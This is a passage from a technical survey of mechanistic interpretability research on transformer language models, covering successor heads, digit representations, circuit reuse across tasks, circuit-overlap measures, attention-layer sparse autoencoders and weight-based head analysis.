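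When the new digit was larger than the old one, the method worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29, but only 53% for months. Months also needed twice the usual $k$. Mod-10 features cannot distinguish all the months, because positions 11 and 12 have the same last digits as positions 1 and 2. In the model, $f_1$ behaved like "November" rather than "January".

The method usually failed when the new digit was smaller than the old one. For example, replacing the 5 in "35" with a 3 gave high logits to a number in the forties instead of the thirties. The head has a greater-than bias, meaning it gives later items in a sequence higher logits than earlier ones. Given "fifth", it gives "ninth" a higher logit than "second", although neither comes next. The mod-10 features do not have this bias, so the head must also use other information about size.

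The mod-10 features also failed to control the head's output for days and letters. When the researchers passed each feature through the head and looked only at the days or only at the letters, they saw no clear pattern of next items. The head increments these sequences too, so it must rely partly on something the mod-10 features don't capture.

### Later evidence on digits

Research on newer models supports the importance of base 10 but suggests that the 2023 account covered only part of the code. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, point out that Gould and colleagues did not look beyond the last digit. They trained probes on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to read every digit of a number. Each probe maps a digit $t$ to a point on a circle:

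$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right)$$

From the third layer onwards, the probes recovered all the digits correctly for 91% of unseen numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral. Probes for base 5 digits were correct for 67% and 72%, and those for most other bases for less than 20%. Probes for the whole number at once almost always failed. Llama represents every number up to 999 as a single token, so its tokenizer does not force it to separate the digits.

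To test whether Llama uses this code, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle. Moving the tens digit, for example, should turn 375 into 325. The model gave the exact intended answer in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. This is much better than chance, but the model probably also stores the number in other ways.

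Neither study tested whether successor heads use these circles, but a circle would make incrementing simple. The digits lie 36 degrees apart, so rotating the circle by 36 degrees turns every digit into the next one, including 9 into 0. A head's OV matrix can perform this rotation because rotation is a linear operation. The ten mod-10 features might then be points on one circle rather than ten independent directions. This would also fit their lack of a greater-than bias, because no point on a circle comes after all the others. However, rotating the last digit is not enough to turn 19 into 20, because the tens digit also has to change.

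Levy and Geva note that other researchers have found separate circles for the days of the week and the months. This could explain why the mod-10 features worked badly for days.

Different models also represent numbers in very similar ways. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the input embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. They treated the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 as a signal and measured which wave frequencies were strongest. All eight models had the same 63 strongest frequencies for numbers, but not for other tokens.

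They also found that probes trained on artificial arithmetic prompts worked poorly on numbers in natural text, while probes trained on natural text worked on both. Gould and colleagues had trained their probe on number tokens without any context, so its accuracy does not show how well it would work on numbers in sentences.

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated where such patterns come from. Number embeddings in every language model they examined have patterns that repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The same periods appear in older word embeddings, and even in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text. A repeating pattern is therefore weak evidence that a model has a usable code for the last digit.

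Their explanation can be reduced to a simple example. Write each number as $n = r + 10m$, where $r$ is the last digit, and suppose that its embedding is a single value:

$$e(n) = A r + B m$$

The term $A r$ repeats every ten numbers, and changing $B$ does not affect how strongly it repeats. If $B$ is zero, all numbers with the same last digit have the same embedding and are easy to identify. If $B$ is large, numbers with different last digits are mixed together, and a linear probe does little better than guessing.

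Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same text. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, probes for a number's last digit scored 85 on a transformer. They scored no better than chance on an LSTM, an older type of network, although its embeddings had stronger repeating patterns. The researchers then replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping the overall frequencies the same. The transformer's embeddings still had repeating patterns, but probes could no longer read the last digit from them. Whether probes can read the digit seems to depend on the words and other numbers that appear near a number.

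Gould and colleagues read the last digit with a linear probe and changed the head's output by editing that digit, which is stronger evidence for the mod-10 features than a repeating pattern alone. The results also help explain why successor heads keep appearing in different models. If transformers trained on similar text learn similar codes for numbers, the same incrementing operation will work in many of them. But a shared code doesn't guarantee a successor head. GPT-2 Large presumably has such a code, yet none of its heads passes the threshold.

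Attention heads may not be the only components that increment numbers. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, returned to the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. The researchers approximated the model's MLP layers with a larger set of sparse features and examined the ones that mattered most for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Several features made large numbers more likely, much as Hanna and colleagues would have predicted. One made even numbers more likely after odd start years. Another was active mainly for start years ending in 1 and made numbers ending in 2 more likely. In ordinary text, this feature was active just before a 2 in numbered lists and dates.

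That last feature looks like one step of succession, carried out in an MLP layer. Goodfire selected the features with a single prompt and chose by hand which to present, so it is unclear how common they are. Still, the results suggest that the greater-than circuit contains more special cases than the smooth comparison described in 2023.

### The successor head in ordinary text

The successor score shows what a head would do with ordered tokens, but not how much of its work involves them. To find out, Gould and colleagues ran Pythia-1.4B on 128 random passages of 512 tokens each from the Pile, the text on which it was trained. At every position, they mean-ablated the direct effect of head 12.0. Where this raised the loss, the head had been helping, and they classified the completion by these rules:

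| Behaviour | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | The next token is the successor of one of the five tokens to which the head attends most | "14- and" is followed by "15" |
| Acronym | The next token is an acronym whose last letter is the first letter of the most-attended token | the head attends to "Defense" and "OSD" follows |
| Greater-than | The next token comes later in the sequence than one of the five most-attended tokens, but is not a successor | the head attends to "first" and "third" follows |
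| Copying | The next token has already appeared and is one of the five most-attended tokens | a name occurs again |

Succession accounted for 38.2% of the total loss reduction. Acronyms, greater-than completions and copying together made up about a third, and 28.7% matched none of the rules. When the researchers replaced the head's output with its output on random text instead of with an average, the shares were 33% for succession, 11% for acronyms, 10% for greater-than and 11% for copying.

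The rules describe the completion, not how the head produced it. With five chances to match, some completions may count as succession or copying by accident. The percentages also leave out every position where the head made the prediction worse. It is still clear that succession is the largest single category and that it accounts for less than half of the cases where the head helped.

The head is very reliable where a text calls for succession. Gould and colleagues collected 64 passages with numbered lists or citations in which the next token was the next label. The labels included digits, letters and Roman numerals. In all 64, ablating head 12.0 lowered the correct label's logit more than ablating any other head did.

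The head's role in predicting acronyms was unexpected. After "You are using Microsoft Test Manager (", for example, it helps the model to predict "MT", the start of the abbreviation. This role can compete with predicting successors, although one might expect a head to combine only roles that never compete. Gould and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "the First Limited Corporation", where the next token could be "Second" or "FLC".

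Head 10.7 is much closer to having a single purpose, since copy suppression accounted for 80% of the sampled completions where the head helped most. The gap is wide, though the two figures aren't exactly comparable, because the 80% is a share of completions and the 38.2% is a share of loss.

The successor score cannot reveal roles such as completing acronyms, because it measures only the small part of the OV circuit that connects ordered tokens. Heads in two models can match on that part and differ everywhere else, so the same kind of head can recur across models even if it has more than one role in each. The tests of head 10.7, by contrast, covered the whole vocabulary and ordinary web text.

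Copy suppression is also useful more often than incrementing. It can help wherever earlier layers predict too strongly that any word will be repeated. Most words have no successor, so a head that only incremented would have nothing to do in most of a text, and training probably uses the spare capacity for other functions.

Successor heads may acquire different additional uses in different models. Gould and colleagues classified the behaviour of only one head on ordinary text, so they do not know whether the successor heads in GPT-2 or Llama-2 also complete acronyms.

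## 2023 to 2026: do parts found in one task serve another?

A researcher can check whether a head is general by looking for it in a second task. Such comparisons address a common complaint about circuit research, that if a model used separate parts for every task, a full collection of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself.

### From names to colours

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick made this comparison for a whole circuit in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They used the Mary-and-John task and a second task called Colored Objects. Each Colored Objects prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. The prompt begins with a similar question and its answer, to show the model that it should reply with a colour.

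GPT-2 small does badly on this task, so they used GPT-2 medium. Over 1,000 prompts it always named one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, against 33% for guessing. Path patching suggested that it works in three steps:

1. Duplicate token and induction heads detect that the object in the question ("pencil") has occurred before.
2. Heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 attend from the end of the prompt to the question and pass on which object it asks about. The researchers call these content gatherer heads.
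3. Mover heads, above all 15.14 and 16.15, attend to the listed colours and copy the one they attend to most.

When the researchers stopped the content gatherer heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the level of guessing. Doing the same to random heads in those layers left it at 49.9%.

The first and last steps use largely the same heads as the Mary-and-John circuit, which the researchers had also traced in GPT-2 medium. They compared the most important 2% of heads at each stage of the two circuits. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. The three inhibition heads and the negative head 19.1 were only in the name circuit, and the three content gatherers were only in the colour circuit. Both circuits detect a repeated word and use it to direct the heads that copy. In the name task the model should avoid copying the repeated word, while in the colour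 task that word identifies the object whose colour the model should copy.

Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects because it seemed to call for a strategy similar to the one used in the name task, so the 78% is not an estimate of how much two arbitrary tasks share. They also traced two less similar tasks in the same model. Only 3 of the 18 components in the greater-than circuit also belonged to the name circuit, and 4 to the colour circuit. In the circuit for prompts such as "The capital of France is", 4 of the 16 components belonged to both the name and colour circuits.

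Those four are all mover heads, but in the capitals task they attend to "France" and promote "Paris" instead of copying "France", presumably because earlier MLP layers have added information about the capital to the vector at "France". The heads move information from the attended word to the end of the prompt in all three tasks, but they copy the word itself in only two.

The overlap also shrank in larger models. For each of the two original tasks, the researchers listed the ten heads with the strongest direct effects. GPT-2 Large had five heads on both lists and GPT-2 XL had none. Yet on the colour task, four of GPT-2 XL's ten name-task heads still acted as mover heads and one as a negative mover head. A larger model may have several heads that can do the same job, and different tasks may rely on different ones.

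### Redirecting the inhibition heads

The inhibition heads were active in the colour task but did not help. They attended to all three colours and to the answer of the example question, so they suppressed right and wrong answers alike. Head 19.1 put most of its attention on the first token of the prompt, which often means a head is doing nothing.

Merullo and colleagues then forced these heads to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours:

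| Heads redirected | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Head 19.1 | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The model made no new mistakes. But the researchers decide which colours count as wrong, so the experiment effectively gives the model the answer. The gain from head 19.1 is therefore unsurprising, since this head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to.

The result for the inhibition heads is more informative, because they work mostly through other heads. After the change, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their direct contribution to the right colour roughly tripled. Both effects are expected from the Mary-and-John circuit. The link between inhibition and mover heads therefore works in both tasks, although GPT-2 medium uses it effectively in only one. Counting shared heads would not have revealed this, because the inhibition heads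 count as a difference between the circuits.

### Numerals, number words and months

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, compared three much more similar tasks. In some prompts for GPT-2 small, for example, several people were born in successive months, and the last month was left out. Other prompts used the same sentences with numerals or number words. The researchers scored the model by the logit of the next item minus the logit of the last item given. To find a circuit, they mean-ablated heads and MLP layers one at a time, and kept a component only if removing it would lower the score below 80% of the full model's.

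Four heads were important in all three circuits. Removing any one of them cost a circuit more than a quarter of its score:

- Head 0.1, a duplicate token head in the Mary-and-John circuit, probably responds to the repeated form of the sentences.
- Head 4.4 links neighbouring items of a sequence. When a prompt contained months in order and numerals out of order, it linked only the months.
- Head 7.11 passes information about the sequence to the end of the prompt.
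- Head 9.1, the successor head, attends to the last item.

Lan and colleagues scored each head by how often the next item in a sequence was among the five tokens the head promoted most. Head 9.1 scored 90.63% on number words, where the average head scored 2.97%, and 87.37% on numerals. But it did not produce months. Given "August", it promoted "eighth" and "ninth" but not "September". Gould and colleagues had ranked months only against other months, so a head could pass their test even if it promoted other kinds of words above the correct month.

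Even so, removing head 9.1 from the months circuit lowered the score by 43%. A later component, possibly the MLP layer directly after the head, may convert the position into a month. In 97% of the months prompts, the logit lens's top prediction changed from the last month given to the next month across this layer. The same happened in over 90% of the number-word prompts and nearly all the numeral prompts. Lan and colleagues think this layer does more of the incrementing than head 9.1, which may only strengthen the result.

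They also ran each circuit on the other tasks, with everything outside it ablated. The scores are percentages of the full model's logit difference:

| Circuit | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81.01 | 48.41 | 113.52 |
| Number words | 87.35 | 81.11 | 103.64 |
| Months | 43.74 | 32.36 | 80.30 |
| Mary-and-John | −6.70 | −15.82 | −9.20 |

The number-words circuit works well on numerals because it contains all but one of the 14 heads in the numerals circuit, plus six more. The numerals circuit lacks those six and keeps less than half of the score on number words. Continuing number words seems to require nearly all the heads that continuing numerals requires, and some additional ones.

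The numerals circuit does very well on months, but the months circuit does poorly on numerals. The two have 8 heads in common out of 19 in either, an overlap of 42%, and this single figure cannot show that transfer works in only one direction. Months may simply need fewer parts, as Lan and colleagues suggest. The search method probably contributes too, since it removes components until the score is just above 80%. The months circuit scores 80% on its own task and the numerals circuit scores 113%, so the months circuit is clearly not the only set of heads that can continue months, or the best one. (A circuit can exceed 100% if it leaves out components that work against the right answer.)

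The Mary-and-John circuit failed on all three tasks even though this version included every MLP layer, so the MLP layers alone cannot explain the transfer between the sequence tasks.

Head 10.7 also appears in the months circuit, where removing it lowers the score by 13%. As with the letter sequences, copy suppression is a likely but untested explanation.

In Llama-2 7B, head 20.17 had a similar role to head 9.1. Lan and colleagues also ablated all the heads in a sequence circuit, some 80 to 90 of the model's 1,024. The model failed on at least 92% of two-digit additions and subtractions, compared with 20% to 33% when they ablated 100 random heads. This is weak evidence that arithmetic uses the same mechanism, since such large sets may include heads that almost any task needs. The effect was smaller when they ablated only the three most important heads and asked which month it would be after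 a given number of months. The model failed on 37% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, compared with 13% when they ablated three random heads.

### Changed prompts, longer training and larger models

A circuit should at least keep working when its own task changes slightly. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the Mary-and-John circuit on prompts that repeat both names. One version adds "Mary was happy" before John gives Mary the drink, and another also adds "Mary sat on a bench". The algorithm proposed in 2022 discards every repeated name, so it should have no name left to predict.

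GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary", but its logit difference fell from 3.48 to 2.12 with one extra sentence and to 1.23 with two. The original circuit, run alone, scored 2.72 and 3.17 in those two cases, much better than the full model it was meant to explain.

The test procedure caused this. The original circuit has no connections from the extra mentions of "Mary" to the duplicate token heads, so the ablation removes that information and the circuit detects only that "John" is repeated. In the full model, inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to both repeated names.

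Nainani and colleagues then repeated the path patching on the new prompts. They found the same 26 heads, with 10 added connections for prompts with one extra sentence and 20 for prompts with two. The new circuits reached 77% and 78% of the model's logit difference. But the 2022 algorithm does not explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. The order of the names is part of the explanation, because the model does better when the right name comes first, and head 2.2 responds mostly to whichever name comes first.

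During training, the heads that carry out an algorithm can change while the algorithm stays the same. Tigges and colleagues followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9, the main successor head, lost that role near the end of training, just as head 11.0 became more active in it.

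To check whether the algorithm had also changed, they measured how much of the task depended on each link in the circuit, such as the one from the inhibition heads to the name movers. They did this at many checkpoints, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The scores were generally above 50% and showed no large shifts when individual heads changed roles. The models differed in some details; the smallest, unlike the others, did not use duplicate token heads.

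This is good evidence that the same kinds of heads, connected in the same way, can persist even if a particular head does not. The evidence comes from one simple task in one family of models, all trained on the same data. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow several algorithms, so models might differ more on them.

### What overlap leaves out

The measured overlap between two circuits depends on where researchers draw their boundaries. With a loose enough cut-off, both circuits would contain every head and the overlap would be 100%. Merullo and colleagues chose 2% as the smallest cut-off that included the relevant heads for both tasks, and say they have no exact way to quantify overlap. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), the highest-ranked neurons for symbolic arithmetic, code and word problems formed a shared core, while lower-ranked neurons were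 more specific to one format, and the overlap did not rise steadily as the circuits grew.

Even with fixed boundaries, the overlap between two circuits can be a misleading sign of whether one will work on the other's task. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) built circuits in GPT-2 small for several tasks and ran each circuit on the others. Across all pairs, overlap and successful transfer were strongly correlated (0.86), mainly because circuits with almost nothing in common rarely transfer and nearly identical ones usually do. For pairs in between, overlap predicted transfer poorly. The circuits for naming a country's capital and for naming a category (diamonds are gems) had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit recovered 61% of the model's performance on capitals, but the capitals circuit recovered only 20% on categories.

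This is partly because the category circuit is much larger. Overlap also counts every component equally, although losing some does far more damage than losing others. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) found a similar mismatch for simple string operations. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped more than most pairs did, yet performed worse on other tasks.

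Running a circuit on another task is a better test. But according to *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), it shares a weakness with ordinary faithfulness tests, because a circuit can score well on either by leaving out negative heads.

A more basic objection is that the model may need the shared components for every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, including the Mary-and-John task, addition and science questions. With their main method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. Circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while circuits found for the same task by two search methods overlapped by only 0.23, so the choice of method affected the result more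 than the choice of task.

Li and Subramani conclude that the overlaps found in the colour and sequence studies need not reflect a shared algorithm. Their objection is sound in general but applies less strongly to these two cases. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six circuits were whole MLP layers. The 78% overlap between names and colours is for attention heads only, and the greater-than circuit in the same model had little overlap with either task. In the sequence study, the Mary-and-John circuit failed even though it included all the MLP layers. The redirected inhibition heads are even stronger evidence, because their effect on the mover heads matched a specific prediction.

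Smaller units do not solve the problem. Li and Subramani's circuits of individual neurons were far more specific to their tasks, but only about 4% of the important neurons on a typical prompt recurred on at least half of the task's prompts.

A head shared by two circuits can also do different things in each. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that heads reused by different tasks often write different outputs. When the same task was prompted in two styles, the styles shared on average 73% of the relevant heads, and these heads wrote the same outputs in both. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two things that can change between tasks: which facts a head responds to and how its output affects later components. A study that checks only where a head attends would miss both changes.

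Low overlap can be equally misleading. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied heads that make models reuse material from the prompt. Searches based on different relations between words found different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly shared some heads, whose effect carried over from one kind of relation to another.

### Arithmetic in digits and in words

Overlap can still help predict when a model will fail. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same additions and subtractions written in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English words, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian. For each format, they selected the 1% of MLP neurons that contributed most to the model's answer, whether or not the answer was right.

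The overlap with the digit circuit was small but followed the same order, at 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate in English (correlation 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), while the trend for Italian was not statistically significant. On individual problems, a model that made little use of its digit circuit almost always gave a wrong answer. Heavy use made a right answer more likely but did not guarantee it.

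The model's uncertainty about its answer predicted mistakes about as well as the circuit measure did in English, and better in Spanish and Italian, although the circuit measure added information that uncertainty did not provide. De Varda and colleagues say that their method identifies which neurons two formats share but not what those neurons compute.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, tested whether heads found in one task matter in another, without measuring overlap. They gave a Pythia model with 410 million parameters long strings made up of two symbols and looked for heads through which the number of each symbol affected the model's preference for "yes" or "no". They then ablated eight of these heads on a task in ordinary English, in which the model reads sixteen reports of an item's state (open or closed, for example) and answers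 whether one state has more support. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when they ablated random heads from the same layers.

Transfer between different orderings of the same symbols was much less reliable. Li and colleagues chose eight heads for one ordering, then swapped those heads' outputs in another ordering to try to reproduce the effect of the symbol counts. The results ranged from −0.84 to 0.89, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than leaving the model unchanged.

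## 2023 to 2024: examining heads without choosing a task first

Comparing tasks reveals only the roles that heads play in those tasks. Researchers can also study a head without choosing a task first, by cataloguing what it does on ordinary text or by working out its function from its weights. In 2023 and 2024 they used both methods, and found that most heads in GPT-2 small seem to have more than one role.

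### A head from a Python circuit

An early example came from a circuit that researchers traced in 2023, in which a small model with four attention layers and no MLP layers predicts the next argument name in a Python docstring. A docstring is the description at the top of a function, and it usually lists the function's arguments in the same order as the definition. Head 1.4 had two roles in the circuit. In the definition, it attended from the comma after an argument to the tokens just before the comma. In the docstring, it was an induction head, attending from the word "param" to the argument name that had followed the previous "param".

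To see what else the head does, members of the team ran the model on 5,000 samples of its training text, which included web pages and code. They collected about 5 million attention patterns, each showing how the head divided its attention at one position, and sorted them with simple rules. A pattern fitted a rule only if the rule accounted for at least 95% of the attention. Most often, the head attended to the last few tokens. The next most common pattern was inactivity, where the head attended to the markers at the start or end of a text. Many patterns fitted no rule, including about 87% of those at line breaks followed by three or seven spaces. In many of these line-break patterns, the head seemed to have a separate role, attending to an earlier line break with deeper indentation.

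The researchers then wrote prompts for three of the roles. At the position where the head should matter, they forced it to attend only to the start of the text:

| Role | Correct top prediction, before and after | Probability of the correct token, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93%, 25% | 0.28, 0.09 |
| Deeper indentation | 100%, 4% | 0.55, 0.11 |
| Previous tokens | 100%, 80% | 0.87, 0.40 |

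Doing the same at other positions made little difference. All three roles therefore matter to the model's predictions, though the docstring task had revealed only two. But the researchers designed these prompts to bring out each role, and did not measure how much of the head's effect on ordinary text the three roles together explain. They also based their sorting only on where the head attends, not on what it writes.

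### Autoencoders for attention layers

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) inspected every head in GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each attention layer on $z$, the concatenated outputs of the layer's twelve heads before the output matrix mixes them.

Because the heads sit side by side in $z$, each feature direction $d_i$ also consists of twelve slices, one per head. A long slice means that the feature comes largely from that head. The share of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is the length of its slice divided by the total length of all the slices:

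$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\|d_{i,k}\|}{\sum_j \|d_{i,j}\|}$$

If all twelve heads contributed equally to a feature, each would score 1/12, or about 0.08.

A test on a two-layer model suggests that this score is informative. The researchers checked whether each feature became active when a particular pair of tokens was about to repeat. Of the 586 features that scored at least 0.6 for a known induction head, 450 met their criterion, compared with only 3 of 500 features that scored below 0.1.

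In the autoencoders for GPT-2 small, at most about 20 features per layer were active at a time on average. When the researchers replaced a layer's output with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, the model kept between 76% and 99% of that layer's benefit to prediction. The researchers could explain about 80% of the features they sampled.

### The inspection of 144 heads

One of the researchers took the ten highest-scoring features for each head in GPT-2 small, read text on which those features were active, and looked for a common theme. Features in the first four layers mostly concerned single words, word pairs and other surface patterns. They became more abstract up to about layer 9, and the last layer mostly made grammatical adjustments.

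In 14 heads (9.7%), all ten features were closely related, so these heads may each have a single role. Another 8 had only one or two exceptions, and 4 had features of exactly two kinds. The remaining 118 had a wider mixture. Kissane and colleagues conclude that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic. Without the 8 heads that had only one or two exceptions, the figure would be 85%.

The paper calls its estimate of how many heads are polysemantic a lower bound. Unrelated features are evidence that a head has more than one role, but a head whose ten examined features are related may still have another role that an eleventh would reveal. The estimate could still be too high if the researcher split one broad role into several. For example, all ten features of head 5.10 track the topic of a text and raise the logits of words that fit it. The researcher counted the head as polysemantic because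 some of the topics had nothing in common, though the paper acknowledges that it could also be a "context" head with one role.

The inspection recovered several known types of head. The person doing it mostly did not know which heads earlier studies had described, so the agreement is not just a matter of expectation. Some of the descriptions can be compared with the roles that Wang and colleagues had assigned in the Mary-and-John circuit:

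| Head | What its leading features have in common | Class in the Mary-and-John circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Repeated tokens | Duplicate token |
| 4.11 | The previous token | Previous token |
| 6.9 | Induction | Induction |
| 9.9 | Copying, usually of names | Name mover |
| 0.1 | The word "of" | Duplicate token |
| 7.9 | Phrases that give reasons, such as "just because" | S-inhibition |
| 9.0 | Specific concepts, such as things done to eyes | Backup name mover |
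| 10.1 | Physical or spatial properties, such as "hard" or "full" | Backup name mover |
| 10.6 | Official titles | Backup name mover |
| 10.10 | Completing capital letters | Backup name mover |
| 8.1 | Copying prepositions | None |
| 8.5 | Constructions such as "either A or B" | None |
| 10.4 | Separators, such as the colon in a time | None |

The first four heads have much the same role in both studies. For the next six, the use found through the task does not seem to be prominent among the head's leading features. The last three heads have roles that nobody had found through a task. For example, head 8.1, which Kissane and colleagues call a preposition mover, attends to an earlier preposition such as "with" or "from" and makes the same preposition more likely to come next.

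Kissane and colleagues' list of notable heads omits both head 10.7, the best-supported case of a head with one main role, and head 9.1, the successor head. Their autoencoders did find suppression features that came mainly from 10.7, and features for the next item in a sequence that relied heavily on 9.1. But they suspect that the autoencoders for the last layers miss some suppression features. The list is only a selection, so the omission of 10.7 is weak evidence, but it suggests that someone who started from this inspection could have overlooked copy suppression.

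The researchers also say that familiar roles are easier to recognise. Induction, duplicate token and successor heads all had names before the inspection began, and a reader who had never heard of them might have described the same features differently or seen no pattern. The inspection therefore drew on the findings of earlier task studies, even though it did not start from a task.

The method can also miss some of what heads do. The researchers ranked features by an imperfect measure and looked at only ten per head, so they could have missed a head's less prominent roles. They also chose features that come mostly from one head. In their two-layer model, three heads each contributed substantially to a feature that marks questions starting with "Which", and inspecting heads one at a time would probably miss such a feature. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) examines this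 problem further. A head that makes no sense on its own may have several roles, belong to a computation spread over several heads, or be the wrong unit to study.

### Two checks on the autoencoders

The leading features of head 10.2 suggested two unrelated roles. One was copying digits, such as completing "Image 5/" with "8" when "Image 2/8" appeared earlier in the text. The other was continuing web addresses with plausible characters, for instance after "pic.twitter.com/". To test this without autoencoders, the researchers wrote prompts for each role and ablated each head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating 10.2 raised the loss most in both cases. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a backup name mover, so it has at least three known uses.

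The second check addressed the long-standing question of why models have so many induction heads. GPT-2 small has two in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5. The features of head 5.1 tended to be active when the text repeated a sequence of at least two tokens, as when it contains "A B C" and later reaches "A B". The researchers call this long-prefix induction. In short-prefix induction, only the current token has to match.

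They tested the difference on random tokens by measuring how much attention each head gave to the token that induction would predict. With one matching token, head 5.5 already gave the predicted token about 0.7 of its attention, while head 5.1 gave it less than 0.3. With two or more matching tokens, head 5.1 gave it more than 0.7.

They also took long-prefix cases from ordinary text and replaced one token in the earlier passage, so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, but head 5.5's was still 0.43. In a random sample of training text, head 5.1 mostly did long-prefix induction and head 5.5 mostly did short-prefix induction. The difference appears in artificial sequences, altered text and unaltered text, which is strong evidence that the two heads are not simply duplicates.

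The distinction may also explain why Wang and colleagues found head 5.5 in the Mary-and-John circuit but not head 5.1. "John" occurs twice in those sentences, but the word before it usually differs, so a head that needs two matching tokens would have little to match.

### What "position" means in the Mary-and-John circuit

Wang and colleagues had shown that the circuit mainly signals to the name movers which position to avoid, but not how the model represents that position. The model might encode the number of words from the start of the sentence, or the distance between the two mentions of "John". Kissane and colleagues applied their autoencoder to layer 5, which contains some of the induction heads, and removed one feature at a time at the second "John". Three features mattered much more than the rest. All three were active on repeated words, and which of them mattered depended on whether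 the first "John" came before or after "and".

This suggested that the signal says which side of "and" the repeated name was on. To test this, the researchers made three changes to the prompts that should not matter if the idea is right:

1. They replaced all the names with random ones.
2. They added filler text at the start, which moves every name to a different position.
3. They added filler text between the two mentions of the repeated name, which changes the distance between them.

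The first mention stayed on the same side of "and". The researchers then ran the original prompts, but at the second "John" they replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 with those from the altered prompts. The model kept 93% of its preference for the right name, where 0% is the result of setting those outputs to zero.

When they changed only "and", to "alongside", the model kept just 43% of its preference. Other replacements gave between 29% (for "including") and 68% (for "plus"). Together, the two results rule out a signal based only on word counts or distances. But a good part of the preference survived without "and", so they do not establish Kissane and colleagues' suggestion that "and" is the whole signal. Some of the remaining preference may come from the names, which this version left unchanged, and some from words such as "plus" having a similar effect to "and".

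The features also suggest that the S-inhibition heads work partly by promoting the right name, depending on the order of the names. The researchers examined how one of these heads, 8.6, affects the attention of name mover 9.9. In "Mary and John", where John is the repeated name, head 8.6 makes the name mover attend less to the name after "and", which is the inhibition that Wang and colleagues described. When the repeated name comes first, as in "John and Mary", head 8.6 makes the name mover attend more to the name after "and", which is the right answer.

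This finding depended on a task, although autoencoders do not require one. The researchers looked at layers 5 and 6 because Wang and colleagues had located the induction heads there, and they identified the important features by their effect on Mary-and-John prompts. They could not repeat the analysis for the whole circuit because the autoencoders for layer 0 and the later layers distorted the model's behaviour on the task too much.

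### Reading functions from the weights

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, assigned functions to heads without using any text. Their method, MAPS, starts from a head's OV table. Researchers had mostly used this table to confirm a function they already suspected, or to look for a single function such as succession. Elhelo and Geva used it to search every head in six models for 20 relations, such as country to capital, word to first letter, verb to past tense and year to following year.

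For each relation $R$, they collected a set $D_R$ of word pairs $(s, t)$, such as France and Paris. A head's score is the share of pairs for which $t$ is among the $k$ tokens the head promotes most when it attends to $s$:

$$\phi_R = \frac{\text{number of pairs in } D_R \text{ with } t \text{ among the top } k \text{ for } s}{|D_R|}$$

In most models, they set $k$ to 1 for copying and 10 for other relations. To find heads that suppress $t$, they reversed the signs in the table. They counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%. This is a low threshold, but random matrices rarely reached it. In GPT-2 XL, 250 of the 1,200 heads passed for at least one relation, compared with 5 of 1,200 random matrices. In the other five models, no random matrix passed.

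The scores agree fairly well with what heads output when the model runs. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.95 for most relations when a head could attend only to the word in question. The correlation often stayed high when the head attended normally, but it fell from 0.67 to 0.36 for the relation between a word and its last letter.

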